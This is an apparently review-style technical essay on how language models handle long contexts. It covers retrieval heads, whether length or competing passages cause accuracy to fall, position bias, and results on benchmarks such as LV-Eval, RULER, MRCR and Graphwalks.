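LongBioBench also has tasks that require more than retrieval. Yang and colleagues tested 18 models on texts of 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. On the "understanding" tasks, which include reworded sentences and first-person biographies, GPT-4o and two Qwen2.5 models with million-token windows averaged more than 85 percent. No model averaged more than 66.5 percent on the reasoning tasks.

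Those tasks include ordering people by age and following a link from one biography to another. They build on the task of retrieving several facts at once, so Yang and colleagues could compare results on the two kinds of task directly. Models often retrieved the facts but failed to combine them. Almost every model was close to perfect at 2,000 tokens, except on one task that the researchers had deliberately made hard, so the models could do the reasoning in a short text.

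When developers trained Qwen2.5-7B further on long texts to extend its context from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, its retrieval improved quickly and was best after 4,000 training steps. Its accuracy on the main reasoning tasks stayed at around 10 percent, except where it could guess between two possible orders. A developer who tracked only needle scores would have missed the lack of progress in reasoning.

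### What happens inside the model

Researchers have found attention heads that do the copying. A transformer contains hundreds of these heads, each of which gives a weight to every earlier token when the model produces the next one. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that give the most weight to a token in the needle as the model writes that same token. For example, if a head's largest weight is on "sandwich" in the needle when the model writes "sandwich", the head has copied that token.

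If k is the set of tokens in the needle and g the set that a head copies, its retrieval score is

|g ∩ k| / |k|.

An attention head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 trials per model, using three needles, 20 lengths and ten depths. In every model they examined, only 3 to 6 percent of the heads scored above 0.1, and they call these retrieval heads. About half or more of the heads scored zero.

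They then disabled these heads. With about 50 disabled, roughly 5 percent of the total, every model's score on the needle test dropped below 50 percent. The models still wrote fluently, but one recommended going to the beach in San Francisco instead of eating a sandwich in Dolores Park. With fewer heads disabled, a model might mention the sandwich but leave out the park. Disabling about 50 other heads, chosen at random, lowered scores much less.

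Retrieval heads also mattered in a more realistic test, where Wu and colleagues asked Mistral-7B-Instruct questions that it couldn't answer from memory because they were about recent news articles. Disabling retrieval heads lowered its F1 score by 9.2 percent in one case and 23.1 percent in another, while disabling random heads had no significant effect. Both losses were much smaller than on the needle test, so either other heads can partly compensate or many of the answers don't need exact copying.

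The retrieval score compares the needle with the model's answer, not with the question, so these results do not prove that models retrieve by matching words. A model that answers "Yuki" in NoLiMa also has to copy the name from the text, even though the question shares almost no words with the needle. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), which uses the same definition, also describes a successful needle test as a copy-and-paste operation. The experiments show how a model reproduces a fact once it attends to the right place, but they do not show how it chooses that place.

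The errors that Wu and colleagues observed fit this distinction, because the retrieval heads had not lost the ability to copy. Sometimes the heads attended to the wrong part of the text, and the model copied something irrelevant. At other times, they attended mainly to the first token, and the model invented an answer.

### Does reasoning close the gap?

A model that reasons before answering could turn an association into a word match. Asked who has been to Helsinki, it could list the city's landmarks, write down "Kiasma" and then look for that word. Such reasoning would still depend on retrieval heads. When Wu and colleagues disabled them, Mistral-7B-Instruct's accuracy hardly changed on questions it answered directly, but fell considerably when it reasoned step by step, because it overlooked information in the question.

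In NoLiMa, telling Llama 3.3 70B to reason step by step raised its accuracy at 32,000 tokens from 56 to 61 percent on one-step questions and from 26 to 34 percent on two-step questions. Modarressi and colleagues then tested models trained to reason, using the ten hardest question-needle pairs. OpenAI's o1 fell from 99.9 percent correct in short texts to 31.1 percent at 32,000 tokens. A version of Llama trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 99.9 to 20.7 percent, and o3-mini fell from 98.8 to 18.9 percent.

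Reasoning therefore helped, but accuracy still fell as the context grew. One possible reason is that a city has many landmarks. The model may leave out the right one, or write down so many that it matches the wrong sentence.

The newer GPT-4.1, from April 2025, did better without any special reasoning. It scored 79.8 percent at 32,000 tokens on the full benchmark, which is 82 percent of its base score of 97.0, while GPT-4o kept only 70 percent of its own base score. Hong and colleagues found that reasoning modes improved mid-2025 models' answers to questions about long chat histories, but the models still did better when given only the relevant parts. All of these models are more than a year old, so we can't tell from their results whether the reasoning models of late 2026 still have the problem.

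### Shortcut or skill?

Whether word matching is a flaw in a test depends on what the tester wants to know. Hong and colleagues argue that people seldom know the exact words of the passage they need, so a test is too easy if its questions contain those words. For example, someone who asks an assistant which supplier has been unreliable may need a sentence about three late deliveries, and the word "unreliable" may not appear in the file.

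People often search for exact names, dates and clause numbers, and a model that finds clause 14.2 because the question mentions it has done what the user wanted. Matching can also be hard when many items look alike, as with the random strings that Roberts and colleagues used. It would be odd to call a right answer in such a case a trick, and the news questions of Wu and colleagues suggest that models use the same copying heads when they work on ordinary documents.

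The objection is stronger when the match exists only because of how the tester built the text. A contract has many clauses about payment, and a lawyer's question about payment will match most of them. In factrecall, by contrast, "modern physics" matches only one passage because the other 14,000 words are about house painters. A high score shows that the model can find a passage when the question repeats its distinctive words, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the model would find the passage from any reasonable question about it.

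Testers could measure the difference without changing the text by asking a second question about the same needle. The biography of Beethoven says that he won the Nobel Prize, so they could ask which person in the book received an award from a Swedish academy. If a model answered the original question at every length but failed the new one as the text grew, its factrecall score would depend heavily on the wording of the question.

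## Does length itself cause the fall, or what fills the text?

A longer text usually contains more passages that resemble the one a question is about. Forty years of council minutes might record one repair to the church clock, while four hundred years would probably record ten. A model asked who repaired the clock then has more text to search and more repairs that it could confuse with the right one. If its score falls, the cause could be the extra text or the extra repairs.

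LV-Eval doesn't fully separate the effect of length from the effect of content, because its longer texts may contain more documents that happen to resemble the evidence. To separate them, researchers have to either add text that resembles nothing in the question or keep the length fixed and change the content.

### How passages compete for attention

An attention head scores the earlier tokens and uses a function called softmax to convert the scores into shares that add up to 1. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, writes the share that goes to the evidence as

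a* = exp(s\*) / (exp(s\*) + Σ exp(sⱼ)),

where s\* is the score of the evidence and the sⱼ are the scores of everything else. Because of the exponential, a small difference in score makes a large difference in attention. An item that scores 8 below the evidence gets about 1/3,000 of its attention, and one that scores 2.5 below gets about 1/12.

These gaps are realistic for at least one model. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) measured them in Llama-3.1-8B, using the heads that retrieve information from the text. A repeated filler sentence about grass and sky scored about 7 to 10 below the passage with the answer. Passages that were on the same subject as the question but did not answer it scored only 2 to 3 below.

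The table applies the formula to passages of equal length. The gap is 8 for irrelevant passages and 2.5 for rivals, which are passages that resemble the evidence.

| What surrounds the evidence | Attention on the evidence (percent) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 irrelevant passages | 75 |
| 2,000 irrelevant passages | 60 |
| 990 irrelevant passages and 10 rivals | 46 |
| 900 irrelevant passages and 100 rivals | 11 |
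| 1,000 rivals | 1 |

Ten rivals lower accuracy more than a thousand extra irrelevant passages do, even though the rivals add nothing to the length. The first hundred rivals lower accuracy by 64 points, and the other nine hundred by only 9 more.

Irrelevant text still has some effect, because a very large number of tiny shares of attention adds up. The formula also describes a single attention head, while a model has hundreds, and it doesn't specify how much attention a model needs to answer correctly.

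### LV-Eval with and without confusing facts

Yuan and colleagues tested models with and without their confusing facts. On multifieldqa-en-mixup at 16k, with the original names, ChatGLM3-6B scored 41.46 without the confusing facts and 31.97 with them. The other models lost less than 5 points, so they suggest that stronger models may be more easily confused. But ChatGLM3-6B also started from a higher score, and it lost 23 percent of that score, compared with 24 percent for LongChat-7B and 28 percent for Yi-6B.

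Adding confusing facts made little difference to scores on hotpotwikiqa-mixup. ChatGLM3-6B's score fell only from 28.5 to 27.1 at 16k, and it rose at 32k. The Wikipedia passages in these texts may already contain so many confusing facts that adding two more has little effect, as the attention formula would predict.

For models with small windows, scores at different lengths are hard to compare because truncation removes some of the confusing facts. Yi-6B is easier to compare because its window should hold the factrecall-en texts up to 128k. With replaced names, the confusing facts reduced its score by 40 percent at 16k, 41 percent at 32k, 33 percent at 64k and 37 percent at 128k. The same two confusing facts therefore had about the same proportional effect at 128k as at 16k.

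The damage depends heavily on whether the names have been replaced.

| Factrecall at 16k | Neither change | Confusing facts only | Replaced names only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3-6B, English | 100 | 100 | 100 | 91.5 |
| LongChat-7B, English | 65.48 | 56.92 | 42.25 | 9.22 |
| Yi-6B, English | 36.89 | 34.97 | 41.78 | 24.88 |
| ChatGLM3-6B, Chinese | 63.19 | 81.58 | 91.83 | 0 |
| LongChat-7B, Chinese | 37.26 | 6.92 | 20.26 | 7.20 |
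| Yi-6B, Chinese | 30.40 | 32.00 | 29.72 | 25.73 |

On the Chinese version, ChatGLM3-6B copes with either confusing facts or replaced names, but scores 0 with both. This is probably because it can still recognise Einstein when only confusing facts are added, and there is only one plausible candidate when only the names are replaced. With both changes, it has to choose between unfamiliar candidates by their wording, which is very similar in Chinese.

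LongChat-7B and Yi-6B show the same pattern in English. The confusing facts lower LongChat-7B's score by 13 percent when the answer is Einstein and by 78 percent when it is Beethoven. LongChat-7B does not follow this pattern in Chinese, where the confusing facts alone reduce its score from 37 to 7.

ChatGLM3-6B's score rises from 0 to 12.5 at 64k, which would be strange if the model simply got worse with length. The score probably rises because truncation sometimes removes the passage about Beckham and keeps the needle. If the two are placed independently, this should happen in about 25, 19 and 11 percent of trials at 64k, 128k and 256k, where the model scored 12.5, 9 and 7.

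Another model, probably Llama3-8B-1M, failed in the same way on texts that it received in full. The passage about Beckham misled it every time in Chinese and 32 percent of the time in English. Yuan and colleagues attribute these answers to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but they don't fit that model's very low scores. They match the 16k scores of Llama3-8B-1M, which are exactly 0 in Chinese and 68 in English.

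Llama3-8B-1M scored no higher than 0.14 on the Chinese version at any length from 16k to 256k, while its English scores stayed between 58 and 79. Length affected its scores much less than the version did.

### The case for length

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence that length itself does harm, in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems that models could usually solve and inserted filler between the information and the question. The problems covered sums of variables, school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and programming (HumanEval).

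The models also had to recite each problem word for word, as a separate check on retrieval. With the MMLU problems extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2 points lower than on the short versions.

This first experiment used Paul Graham's essays as filler, which might have distracted the models. Du and colleagues therefore replaced the essays with whitespace, and accuracy still fell. It also fell when they put the whitespace first, with the information and the question next to each other at the end.

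Finally, they masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the problem. The tokens kept their positions, so the information was still 30,000 positions away from the question.

| Percent correct | Llama-3.1-8B, no filler | Llama-3.1-8B, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral-7B, no filler | Mistral-7B, 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of variables | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
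| GSM8K | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| HumanEval | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

Distracting text can't explain these losses, because the model had no visible filler to attend to. Du and colleagues conclude that length alone can make a model worse at using information it can retrieve.

As a remedy, they also tried having the model recite the relevant information, then solve the problem from that recitation in a new, short prompt. On GSM8K problems with about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 35.5 to 66.7 percent. The result supports the idea that the model had access to the information but used it badly in a long prompt.

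Larger models were less affected, at least by whitespace. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 summed the variables perfectly with 30,000 whitespace tokens in between. On GSM8K, GPT-4o lost 7 points and Gemini gained 6.

These experiments mainly measure problem-solving. Factrecall requires a model to find a name that appears in the text, which is closer to recitation, a task the models still did well at 30,000 tokens. A model could therefore show every effect that Du and colleagues describe and still do well on factrecall.

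### The case for content

Liu tested retrieval directly. Each text contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to complete a sentence giving the river's code. Liu kept the length of the text and the position of the evidence the same and changed only the surrounding filler. The neutral filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. The competing filler was sentences with the same form as the evidence, giving codes for randomly chosen nouns.

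Qwen2.5-1.5B could take in 32,000 tokens. With neutral filler, its accuracy stayed between 0.96 and 1.00 at every length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. With competing filler at the same lengths, it fell to between 0.11 and 0.21.

Liu also measured how much less probability the model gave the correct code than it did when the text contained only the evidence. A loss of x nats means the probability was multiplied by e⁻ˣ. At 32,000 tokens, the median loss was 0.004 nats with neutral numbers, which is less than half a percent of the original probability. With competing statements, it was 4.76 nats, which leaves less than a hundredth of the original probability.

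Attention on the evidence predicted the loss much better than length did. Across 126,473 trials on five models with texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the logarithm of 1/a\* explained 35 to 58 percent of the variance in the loss, and the logarithm of length explained 2 to 8 percent. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost almost nothing until attention on the evidence fell to about 0.35, below which its losses rose steeply.

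### Is masking a fair test of length?

Liu objects that masking not only lengthens a text but also leaves gaps of thousands of positions between small groups of tokens. Training included no such gaps, so a drop in accuracy could come from them rather than from the length.

Liu compared masked filler with the same filler left visible. At 32,000 tokens, masking reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 points, to 0.52, while the visible filler did not reduce it. If masking measured only the effect of length, the visible filler should have reduced accuracy at least as much.

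One of Du and colleagues' own results supports the same conclusion. Llama-3.1-8B lost 50 points on HumanEval when the filler was masked, but only 19.4 when the filler was visible whitespace.

Whitespace may be a poor control too. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1 percent without filler and 57.5 percent with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text, but 36.0 percent with the same amount of whitespace. Long runs of blank space are presumably rare in training data, so they may reduce accuracy more than ordinary words do.

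The objection weakens Du and colleagues' evidence, but some of it still stands. Liu repeated their masking experiment on MMLU and found similar losses of 11 to 18 points on two models, but did not test visible neutral text beyond 4,000 tokens on MMLU. Liu accepts that length may still harm reasoning. The losses with ordinary essays don't depend on masking or whitespace, though essays are not perfectly neutral.

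### Rivals that contradict the evidence

Liu's competing filler differs from LV-Eval's confusing facts in that some of its sentences gave the river a different code, because the nouns came from a list of only 51. A text of 32,768 tokens contained about 50 such contradictions on average, and nothing in it showed which code was right. Even a perfect reader would have to guess, and would be right about 2 percent of the time. An accuracy of 0.11 to 0.21 therefore does not simply reflect a failure to find the evidence.

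In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, where Liu could separate the two kinds of rival sentence, nearly all the loss of accuracy came from contradictions, in which another sentence also gave a code for the river. Accuracy was 0.97 to 1.00 with no contradictions and 0.25 to 0.52 with at least one. Rival sentences that gave codes for other nouns made almost no difference.

LV-Eval's confusing facts are of this second, milder kind, since the annotators removed contradictions. They still reduced ChatGLM3-6B's Chinese factrecall score from 91.8 to 0, although Liu's results suggest that such facts do little harm. The wording of the questions may explain the difference. Liu's question repeats the evidence word for word, so the noun "river" identifies the right sentence. Factrecall's question paraphrases the needle, and in Chinese the confusing fact's wording is almost as close to the question as the needle's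 is.

Every competing text of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one contradiction, so Liu's experiment can't show the effect of milder competing text at those lengths. The main experiments used one artificial task and models of at most 3 billion parameters. Liu tested only Qwen2.5-1.5B with neutral filler up to 32,000 tokens, and OLMo-2-1B lost some accuracy with neutral filler at just 2,048 tokens. Liu measured attention without changing it, so the link between attention and errors is a correlation.

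### Other experiments at a fixed length

Gao and colleagues used longer texts and ordinary questions about Wikipedia content. They filled 128,000 tokens with a mixture of weak filler and rival passages on the same subject as the question, after removing rivals that contained the answer. Accuracy fell steeply when they added the first rivals and then levelled off, much as the attention formula predicts. On one dataset, 58 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's total loss in accuracy had occurred by the time rivals made up a tenth of the filler. With a steady decline, 10 percent of the loss would have occurred by that point.

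A second experiment suggests that length itself causes the fall. Gao and colleagues started with a 131,000-token text, of which a fifth was rival passages and the rest random Wikipedia passages, and removed only the random ones. In a parallel version, they started with four fifths rival passages and removed only those. As the text shrank to 47,000 tokens, accuracy improved by almost the same amount in both versions.

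The models improved noticeably when their random passages were removed, which the formula doesn't predict. In the numerical example, with 200 rivals and 800 irrelevant passages, attention on the evidence is 5.65 percent. Removing all 800 irrelevant passages raises it to only 5.74 percent. Either length lowers accuracy in a way the formula leaves out, or random Wikipedia passages compete more for attention than the repeated sentence used to measure the gap.

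Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, varied only how closely real passages matched the question. They gave two small models 20 snippets of 50 words each, one with the answer and 19 that a keyword search had ranked highly. Then they replaced 15 of the 19 with low-ranked snippets.

With the answer alone, Phi-2 answered 52.5 percent of the questions with an exact match. This fell to 24.5 percent with 19 strong rivals and rose to 30.5 percent after the swap. The swap restored about a fifth of the loss, but the rest isn't necessarily due to length, because four strong rivals remained. With 80-word snippets, the swap hardly helped the other model, Qwen2.5-1.5B.

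Adding whole documents has a smaller effect on more recent models. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) uses 270 questions about reports, papers and manuals. It adds two or four other documents, either on a similar subject or chosen at random, with the two kinds matched for length.

| Percent correct | Source alone | 2 random documents | 2 similar documents | 4 random documents | 4 similar documents |
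|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3 | 76.7 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 70.7 |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 71.1 | 72.6 |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4 | 72.6 | 73.3 | 70.7 | 68.2 |

Adding similar documents lowered gpt-5-mini's score by 3 to 4 points more than adding random ones of the same length, and the difference is statistically significant when the two sizes are pooled. The other two models show no consistent pattern. With two documents added, the median length was already about 85 pages including the source, so a loss of a few points suggests that these models handle both length and similar subjects fairly well.

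Arjmandi shortened BABILong texts to a quarter of their length without removing any of the hidden statements, and the weaker models gained most. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 0.20 to 0.28 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 0.33 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 barely changed. Those two also didn't change significantly on GraphWalks, where a model has to follow links in a long list. BABILong's filler comes from old books, as in factrecall-en, so it should contain few passages that could be mistaken for the hidden statements. The weaker models' gains are therefore some evidence that length lowers accuracy even when the filler is nearly neutral.

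### Do rivals do more harm in longer texts?

Length and distractors could also worsen each other's effects. Hong and colleagues tested this with a needle that closely matched its question, which was about the best writing advice from a college classmate. They tested the needle alone, with one distractor and with four. One distractor gave advice from the same classmate, but the narrator no longer believed it. Another gave the worst advice.

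A single distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. The drop they caused grew with the length of the text, even though the number of distractors stayed the same. Extra distractors can't explain that growth unless the essays and papers that filled the text contained similar advice. Yi-6B's factrecall scores show no such growth between 16k and 128k, so the effect may depend on the model or on the wording of the distractors.

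Some distractors were more harmful than others, and models failed on them in different ways. Claude models tended to answer that the text didn't contain the information, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. Both failures count the same in a score that counts only right answers.

Questions that need several facts may be more sensitive to added text. In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) compared SQuAD, where the answer is in one passage, with HotpotQA, which is multi-hop. They kept a window of up to 256 tokens around the answer and put unrelated passages from the same dataset in front of it.

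| Percent exactly right | 256 tokens | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, HotpotQA | 57.5 | 40.5 | 33.0 | 30.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, HotpotQA | 50.5 | 32.0 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| GPT-4.1, SQuAD | 63.5 | 59.0 | 59.5 | 57.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, SQuAD | 54.5 | 54.5 | 55.5 | 52.0 |

Dhara and Sheth suggest a simple model in which attention on the evidence is proportional to its share of the text. Results on SQuAD contradict this, since GPT-4.1 keeps 90 percent of its score when the evidence's share falls from the whole text to an eighth of it.

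The steep fall on HotpotQA may also come from guessing, rather than from the difficulty of combining facts. The two passages that a question needs may not both fit into 256 tokens, so the model may often have only the one with the answer. In a short text it can guess, because there are few other names or dates to choose from. Added passages supply more candidates and make the guess less accurate. The fall would then be an effect of content. The texts also had at most 2,048 tokens, so the result can't be extended to 256k with any confidence.

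### Where the evidence is

The position of the relevant passage is a third possible influence on accuracy. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues reported that models answered best when the passage was near the beginning or end of the input and worst when it was in the middle, an effect they called "lost in the middle". They tested models that are now several generations old, and later studies have found less consistent results.

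*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reviews later studies, which found that some models favour the beginning and others the end, and that the bias changes with the length and the task. Hong and colleagues saw no notable effect of depth in their needle tests.

*Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) links positional bias to how much of the context window the input fills. Models were consistently worse at using information in the middle of inputs that filled up to about half the window. In longer inputs, information at the beginning lost its advantage, and models did better the closer the information was to the end. The same 128,000-token text could therefore produce a different pattern in a model with a 128,000-token window than in one with a million-token window.

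Some recent models still have trouble with problems placed in the middle of the input, even when the input is short. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) placed a school mathematics problem among about 8,000 tokens of filler, which apparently consisted of solved problems. When the problem was in the middle, a Qwen model solved 4 percent of 50 problems, MiMo-v2-Flash 22 percent and Kimi k2.5 40 percent. Repeating the problem in the middle raised MiMo-v2-Flash to 70 percent and Kimi k2.5 to 92 percent, but the Qwen model stayed at 4 percent.

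At 8,000 tokens, with one copy of the problem in the middle and another at the end, all nine models came within 4 points of their accuracy with the problem only at the end, so total length was not the main obstacle. At 64,000 tokens, however, the extra copy fully restored accuracy in only two of the four models for which the paper reports this comparison. The other two remained 10 and 12 points below their accuracy with the problem only at the end.

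Researchers disagree about where the bias comes from. *Lost in the Middle* (2025), which shares its title with the 2023 paper, traces it to the training tasks. Models trained to recall information from far back favoured the beginning, models trained to recall recent information favoured the end, and models trained on both did worst in the middle. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) instead derives the weakness mathematically from the structure of deep transformers, so that it exists before any training, and finds that it deepened over the first 100 training steps. The two explanations are compatible if training strengthens a bias that the design creates, but they differ on whether changing the training data could remove it.

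A stable position bias wouldn't make average scores fall with length. Factrecall spreads its needles evenly through the text at every length, so a model that misses only those in the middle third would score about 67 at both 16k and 256k. Position can contribute to the fall only if the weak region takes up a larger share of the text, or accuracy there drops, as the text gets longer.

### What each account predicts for factrecall at 256k

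A model whose window holds the whole English factrecall text gets sixteen times as much of an old book at 256k as at 16k, but still only one needle and two confusing facts.

If length itself lowers the score, the score should be lower at 256k than at 16k even without the confusing facts. If competing facts lower it, adding the confusing facts should reduce the score at every length, but the score should stay about level as the text grows, because the number of confusing facts doesn't change and the book adds almost nothing about physicists.

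The attention formula gives a prediction in between. Suppose the needle and the confusing facts are each about 100 tokens long, and the texts are about 17,000 tokens long at 16k and 270,000 at 256k. With the same gaps as before, attention on the needle falls from 82 to 48 percent. If the book is so unlike the question that it scores 10 below the needle instead of 8, attention falls only from 85 to 78 percent. An account based on competition can therefore also predict a fall with length, and the size of the fall depends on how irrelevant the filler is.

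Llama3-8B-1M, which received every text in full, improved up to 128k and then dropped at 256k. The improvement suggests that length doesn't always do harm, while confusing facts can't easily explain the drop because their number didn't change. Yi-6B's English score without confusing facts fell from 41.8 at 16k to 35.0 at 128k, which suggests that length does modest harm. On loogle-SD-mixup, where the filler consists of other documents from the same collection, Llama3-8B-1M lost 79 percent of its score between 16k and 256k, compared with 15 percent on factrecall-en. The questions also differ, but the contrast suggests that the type of filler matters a great deal.

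A direct test would put 32 confusing facts into the 256k text, making them as dense as at 16k. With the first set of gaps, attention on the needle would fall from 48 to 22 percent, so the score should be much lower if content matters. If only length matters, the 30 extra sentences should make no difference.

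## How do the models of 2025 and 2026 score at these lengths?

The best recent score is from GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, on MRCR, a test with eight near-identical requests hidden in a long conversation. OpenAI reports that the model scored 100.0 percent on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3 percent on texts of 512,000 to a million tokens. LV-Eval's 256k English texts are about 341,000 tokens long, which puts them in the first range. The software developer Simon Willison commented that OpenAI may have overcome one of the field's lasting challenges.

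Models still do poorly on other tests with long texts. In Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, they work through long, fragmented medical records of the kind that insurance reviewers read. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest pass rate, 43.9 percent, and GPT-6 Astra passes 41.7 percent. Each model gets a single score for records of all lengths, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty comes from length and how much from the medical reasoning. Measuring how much accuracy still falls with length requires tests that report each length separately.

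### Several needles, chains and counts

RULER, which Hsieh and colleagues published in 2024, keeps the needle test and adds harder tasks. In some, the text contains many needles of the same form, each pairing a key with a number. The model has to find the number for one key, the numbers for several keys, or all the numbers for a single key.

In another task, the model has to trace a value through short assignments scattered across the text, such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2, and name every variable whose value is 12345. If it misses the second assignment, it has no reason to include X2 or X3.

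In RULER's aggregation task, the model gets a very long list of words and must identify the most frequent ones. No single part of the list contains the answer, so a model that is good only at finding things can't do the task. RULER also includes ordinary questions whose supporting passages are mixed in with unrelated ones.

As Roig notes, many models that claimed windows of 32,000 tokens or more did poorly on RULER at that length. Newer models do much better. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 models on texts of 8,000 to a million tokens. It replaced RULER's aggregation tasks, on which the best models already scored near the maximum, with Oolong, a newer test in which the model must collect related facts from distant parts of the text and count or compare them.

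### One reply out of eight

MRCR ("multi-round coreference resolution"), which Arjmandi also used, tests whether a model can reproduce the reply to one of several identical requests for a short piece of writing. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* gives the example "Return the 2nd poem about tapirs". OpenAI's second version, MRCR v2, has two, four or eight identical requests, and developers mostly report results for eight, the hardest setting.

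The model has to work out which of the eight poems came second. It can't do this by matching words alone, because a search for "poem" and "tapirs" leads to all eight equally.

The score measures how similar the model's text is to the correct reply. It is 2M / T, where M is the number of matching characters and T is the total number of characters in the two texts. Suppose the second poem is "The tapir swims by night." and the model returns the first one, "The tapir sleeps by day." The matching stretches are "The tapir s", "s by " and the full stop, or 17 characters in all. The two lines have 49 characters together, so the wrong poem scores 34/49, or 0.69.

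Real replies are longer and should overlap much less, but a wrong choice can still score above zero. If a wrong reply typically scored 0.2, a model that picked one of the eight at random would average 0.125 + 0.875 × 0.2, or 30 percent. Scores in the thirties may therefore be little better than guessing. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only exact matches, so their MRCR scores aren't comparable with OpenAI's.

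### A graph written out as text

Graphwalks, also from OpenAI, gives the model a list of one-way links between named points, or nodes. A very small version could look like this:

A → B, C → D, B → E, A → C, F → D, E → G

One type of question asks for a breadth-first search (BFS), which means starting at one node and moving outwards one step at a time. For example, a question might ask which nodes are two steps from A. If A links to B and C, B links to E, and C links to D, the answer is D and E. A model that misses the link from A to C never reaches D and answers only E. That answer has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, which gives an F1 score of 0.67.

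The other type asks for a node's parents, the nodes that link to it. The parents of D are C and F. Finding parents is easier because the model needs only one pass through the list, while a breadth-first search needs a new pass for every step.

Graphwalks has no filler, so a longer text means a larger graph, and any line in it could matter. This makes the test closer to RULER's tracing task than to a needle in a haystack, and a fall in the score can reflect the larger graph as well as the longer text.

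### MRCR scores by length

The scores below come from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra page and *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026). A dash means neither page gives a score. The second column shows which of LV-Eval's English length levels falls in each range, assuming 60 to 80 words per 100 tokens.

| Tokens | LV-Eval level | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
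| 4K–8K | – | 97.3 | 98.1 | – | – | – |
| 8K–16K | – | 91.4 | 93.0 | – | – | – |
| 16K–32K | 16k | 97.2 | 96.5 | – | – | – |
| 32K–64K | 32k | 90.5 | 90.0 | – | – | – |
| 64K–128K | 64k | 86.0 | 83.1 | – | – | – |
| 128K–256K | 128k | 79.3 | 87.5 | – | – | 59.2 |
| 256K–512K | 256k | 57.5 | 81.5 | 91.5 | 100.0 | – |
| 512K–1M | – | 36.6 | 74.0 | 73.8 | 96.3 | 32.2 |

Up to 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are never more than 3 points apart. Above that length, GPT-5.5 leads by 8, then 24, then 37 points as the texts get longer. A test that stopped at 128,000 tokens would not have shown this improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 10 points higher than GPT-5.5 between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens but no higher on the longest texts, where only GPT-6 Astra beats GPT-5.5.

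*Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) describes how a short context window can hide a fall in accuracy. GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model, had a window of 256,000 tokens, so its MRCR curve ended there. The decline beyond 256,000 tokens became visible only when GPT-5.4 extended the window to a million.

Small differences in the table mean little. Huang and colleagues used 792 eight-needle questions over eight lengths, or about 99 per length. If OpenAI used about as many, a score of 85 percent has a standard error of 3.6 points, so GPT-5.5's rise from 83.1 to 87.5 could easily be chance. Even a perfect score on 100 questions is consistent with a true error rate of up to 3 percent. The uncertainty is probably larger, because several questions can share the same conversation.

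### Graphwalks scores

Graphwalks was harder for the models of early 2026. The first four rows of the next table come from OpenAI, and the last two come from the website Agentpedia, which takes them from Anthropic's own results. All scores are F1, in percent.

| Model | BFS, 256K tokens | BFS, 1M | Parents, 256K | Parents, 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 62.5 | 9.4 | 82.8 | 44.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 | 90.1 | 58.5 |
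| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 41.2 | – | 72.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.9 | – | 93.6 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 | – | 83.3 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 | – | 97.5 |

GPT-5.4 keeps 15 percent of its BFS score when the text grows from 256,000 to a million tokens, GPT-5.5 keeps 62 percent, and Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, keeps 87 percent. The parents task is easier than BFS for every model scored on both. Mythos 5 is nearly perfect on the parents task at a million tokens but still makes many errors on BFS, so it seems to struggle with following links over several steps rather than with finding a single link.

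Scores for the newest Claude models are harder to compare with these. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, each report only one test in their long-context sections, ProgramBench. In ProgramBench, a model receives a compiled program and its documentation and has to write code that behaves the same way. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6 percent of the hidden checks, Fable 5 86.3 percent and Opus 5 85.4 percent.

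Anthropic prefers ProgramBench because it resembles practical work, and says that the model's context reaches up to a million tokens during the tasks. But the score depends on both reading and programming and has no breakdown by length, so a model could score 87.6 percent even if its recall declined after 256,000 tokens.

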